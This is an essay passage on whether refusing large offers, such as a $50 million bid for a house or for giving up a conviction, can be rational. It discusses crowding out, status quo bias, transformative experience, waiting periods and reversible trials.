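The two women had several reasons for refusing. Bare said she had never wanted to leave her land, and no study could show that she was wrong about that. But they also doubted that the project would create the promised jobs, and feared that it would pollute or use up the water. Those are predictions, which good evidence could make more or less reasonable.

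After the family refused, the company assembled other land from willing sellers, and the local planning commission approved rezoning more than 2,000 acres. If the data centre goes ahead, it will stand next to the family's farm. Anyone in their position needs to compare the money with living beside a data centre, not with the farm as it used to be. Ana's buyer has promised that she can go on living as before, but she should ask whether it also plans to buy the plots around hers.

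She can't easily check that the buyer is honest, so some distrust is reasonable even though it tells the truth. Putting the $50 million in escrow would assure her that she will be paid, but she still wouldn't know what the buyer means to build. If that worries her, she needs to see the plans and perhaps have a contract that limits how the buyer can use the land.

### People who would say yes for nothing

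Money can also make people less willing to do something they would have done for free. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, begin with Richard Titmuss's 1970 claim that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty. Economists had generally assumed that a payment would add to people's other motives.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee tested this with surveys in Switzerland about a proposed nuclear waste site. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) gives their figures. In a survey of 305 residents, 50.8% would accept the site without compensation but only 24.6% with it, a drop of about 80 people. In another survey of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

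If payment were only an extra benefit, anyone willing to accept the site for nothing should also accept it with payment. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain the refusals by *crowding out*, in which payment weakens people's willingness to accept the site as a civic duty. On this view, the residents understood the offer. They had been asked first to make a sacrifice and then to make a sale, and they could reasonably answer differently.

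Alternatively, the money may have made the site seem more dangerous, as Cryder and colleagues found that higher pay made medical studies seem riskier. The percentages alone do not show which explanation is right. The difference matters for informed refusal because a resident who wrongly infers danger from the payment needs correcting, while one who refuses because the offer seems to put safety up for sale does not.

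The residents were answering a survey, and payment does not always have this effect. In a 2022 working paper, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues report a randomised choice experiment in which the prospect of a nearby waste repository reduced people's acceptance of nuclear power, but economic incentives could help to overcome this opposition.

Crowding out could explain why Ana might give her plot to a hospital but refuse to sell it to the buyer. It might matter even more for her vote. She may often vote as a trusted friend recommends, yet be insulted by an offer of $50 million to do the same.

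### Preferring things as they are

If Ana trusts the buyer, sees no danger and would sell to somebody else, she may be refusing out of habit. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines *status quo bias* as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. It cites a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and 5.7% wanted the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and 5.8% wanted to pay more for the reliable service.

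Preferring to keep what one has is not always a bias. In another experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a bar of chocolate, and about 90% declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord point out that the students may have become attached to their gifts, which need not be irrational. Ana may likewise be attached to her house.

Their *reversal test* is a way to look for the bias. For example, most people who think it would be bad to raise human intelligence, even with a safe method, would also think it bad to lower it. So they must believe that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few points on a scale are likely to be best in this way, so it would be a coincidence if we were at one, and people who think we are should explain why.

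People sometimes have good reasons to refuse a change that looks like an improvement. The United States might sensibly keep its old units of measurement because changing to metric would be expensive, even if metric units are better. A change may also carry a small chance of a large loss, or alter someone so much that she becomes a different person. The reversal test shifts the burden of proof to those who prefer the status quo, but it does not show that they are wrong.

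Ana can ask a similar question about the plot sale, although it has no scale that she could move along in both directions. Suppose she had sold the house last year for $50 million, and the buyer now offered to sell it back for the same price. If she would rather keep the money, she needs a reason for not selling today. Avoiding the trouble of moving might be worth thousands of dollars to her, but hardly tens of millions. If she would pay $50 million to get the house back, habit is probably not her reason for refusing to sell. She may want to stop whatever the buyer would build there.

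For changes to the mind, Bostrom and Ord have a stronger version called the *double reversal test*. They imagine that a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. People take a permanent treatment that raises their intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone will become cleverer than they were at the start. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this, so it seems the treatment would have been worth taking even without the poison.

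Ana could try this on her conviction that people should never sell their beliefs. Suppose an illness is making the conviction stronger, and she takes a permanent treatment that weakens it by the same amount. Later she recovers, and the conviction starts to get weaker than it is today. If she would act to restore it, she values it at its present strength and is not just reluctant to interfere with her mind. If she would let it fade, she has less reason to refuse $50 million from a buyer who wants to weaken it.

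But the buyer wants to remove the conviction altogether, and Bostrom and Ord accept that their test is less decisive for very large changes. The test also covers only consequences, so it does not address Ana's reason if she thinks taking money for a belief would be wrong whatever happened afterwards. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord think, and that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked.

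The test also checks for only one kind of mistake. An adviser who used it on people who refuse, without asking whether the money had distorted the judgment of people who accept, would again be questioning only the refusals.

### Experiences that nobody can value beforehand

These tests require Ana to compare her present life with her life after the change. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people sometimes cannot make this comparison. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise, such as what it is like to see colour. Some also change what she cares about. Paul calls experiences that do both *transformative*, and thinks having a first child is often transformative.

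Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful and that you can't understand it until you try it. But they now have a vampire's tastes. You do not know what the life would be like for you, or whether to judge it by your present tastes or by the ones you would acquire. She concludes that you cannot choose rationally in the ordinary way, by estimating how good each life would be for you and picking the better one.

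Whether Ana accepts or refuses, she needs an estimate of how good her life would be after the change. If she can't make one, "I cannot imagine what it would be like" is no better a reason for refusing than for accepting, though people often treat it as an argument for caution.

Bostrom and Ord go further and argue that unimaginable benefits can count in favour of a change. They picture a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen music, literature or humour. This argument works well for greater intelligence, which helps people with almost anything they want to do, but poorly for removing one of Ana's convictions, a change the buyer has chosen for its own purposes. That change might also have harms that she can't imagine.

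Critics of Paul reply that someone who has never had a child can ask many parents, including ones who resemble her, and use their answers to estimate her own chances of being happy. The first person to sell a conviction would have no one to ask. Paul would also object that Ana cannot learn from other people's answers what the experience would be like for her, or whose tastes should count.

But Ana may not need to know what the change would feel like. If she accepts because the money will save her child, or refuses because she thinks her conviction is true, she can explain her choice without imagining her later experiences. Paul suggests that people can decide whether they want to discover what a new life is like, whether or not they will enjoy it. This too could justify either choice, since Ana may prefer not to find out.

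Selling the house is a much weaker example of a transformative choice. Ana has never been rich, and a fortune might change her friendships and ambitions. But she can ask people who suddenly became rich what it was like, and if she hated having $50 million, she could give most of it away.

### Waiting periods, trials and offers that stay open

A waiting period lets excitement or the effect of a persuasive conversation wear off, and it gives Ana time to check what the buyer has told her. Even a year of waiting will not teach her what it is like to lose a conviction. Waiting would also do little for someone who refuses because the thing is not for sale.

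Many cooling-off rules let people cancel a contract after signing, as Bare wanted to do. These rules correct only hasty acceptances. To protect people who refuse too quickly, the buyer would have to keep the offer open for the same period. Ana could then give a provisional yes or no and confirm or change it some months later.

She could also try living elsewhere before deciding whether to sell the house. The buyer could pay for her to rent another home for six months while her own stood empty. She would find out how much she missed it, which could correct her if she had overestimated or underestimated this.

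A reversible trial of a changed mind would be much more valuable, if anyone could make one safe. Suppose Ana thinks the change is equally likely to leave her the equivalent of $100 million better off or $150 million worse off, after counting the payment. Accepting immediately would lose her $25 million on average, so she should refuse. If she could first learn from a trial which outcome to expect, she would accept only in the good case and gain $50 million on average. If the amounts were reversed, so that she might gain $150 million or lose $100 million, accepting immediately would gain her $25 million on average, so she should accept even without a trial. Accepting only after a good trial would gain her $75 million on average. The trial is therefore worth $50 million to her in both cases.

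It is hard to decide who should judge the trial. If the buyer asked Ana to decide while her conviction was suppressed, she might see no reason to want it back. She might also prefer the changed state simply because it had become her present one, much as the students kept their mugs. So the trial should end automatically, and she should decide after her old mind has returned. She could keep a diary during the trial and let friends tell her how she had behaved.

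Her two selves might still disagree. The changed Ana might write that she was happier without the conviction, and the restored Ana might be horrified to read it. She would then know what the change was like, but not which self to believe. A trial could also mislead her about the permanent change, because a week without the conviction might feel like a holiday, but thirty years without it could alter her friendships and her work. If the temporary procedure did not fully restore her old mind, she would already have undergone part of the change she was trying to judge.

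If Ana's child needs treatment within a month, a year's waiting period has the same effect as a refusal, unless someone pays for the treatment in the meantime. If the buyer did so, Ana could take the full year. Otherwise, a shorter period with intensive advice might be the best available protection.

But if the offer never expires, Ana has to keep refusing it, and perhaps keep explaining herself to her husband. She should be able to end the offer early, once she has had a reasonable time to change her mind.

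Ma (2026), in *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers*, reports that Mervin Raudabaugh, 86, refused $60,000 an acre for 261 acres in Pennsylvania. He had worked the land for more than six decades and said he did not want to see it destroyed. He then sold the development rights for just under $2 million to a trust that will keep the land for farming. He still has the farms, but no developer can now build on them, whatever price it offers. If Ana felt as sure about her conviction, she might also want to put it beyond the reach of later offers. But that decision would also be hard to undo, so an adviser should question it as carefully as a decision to sell.
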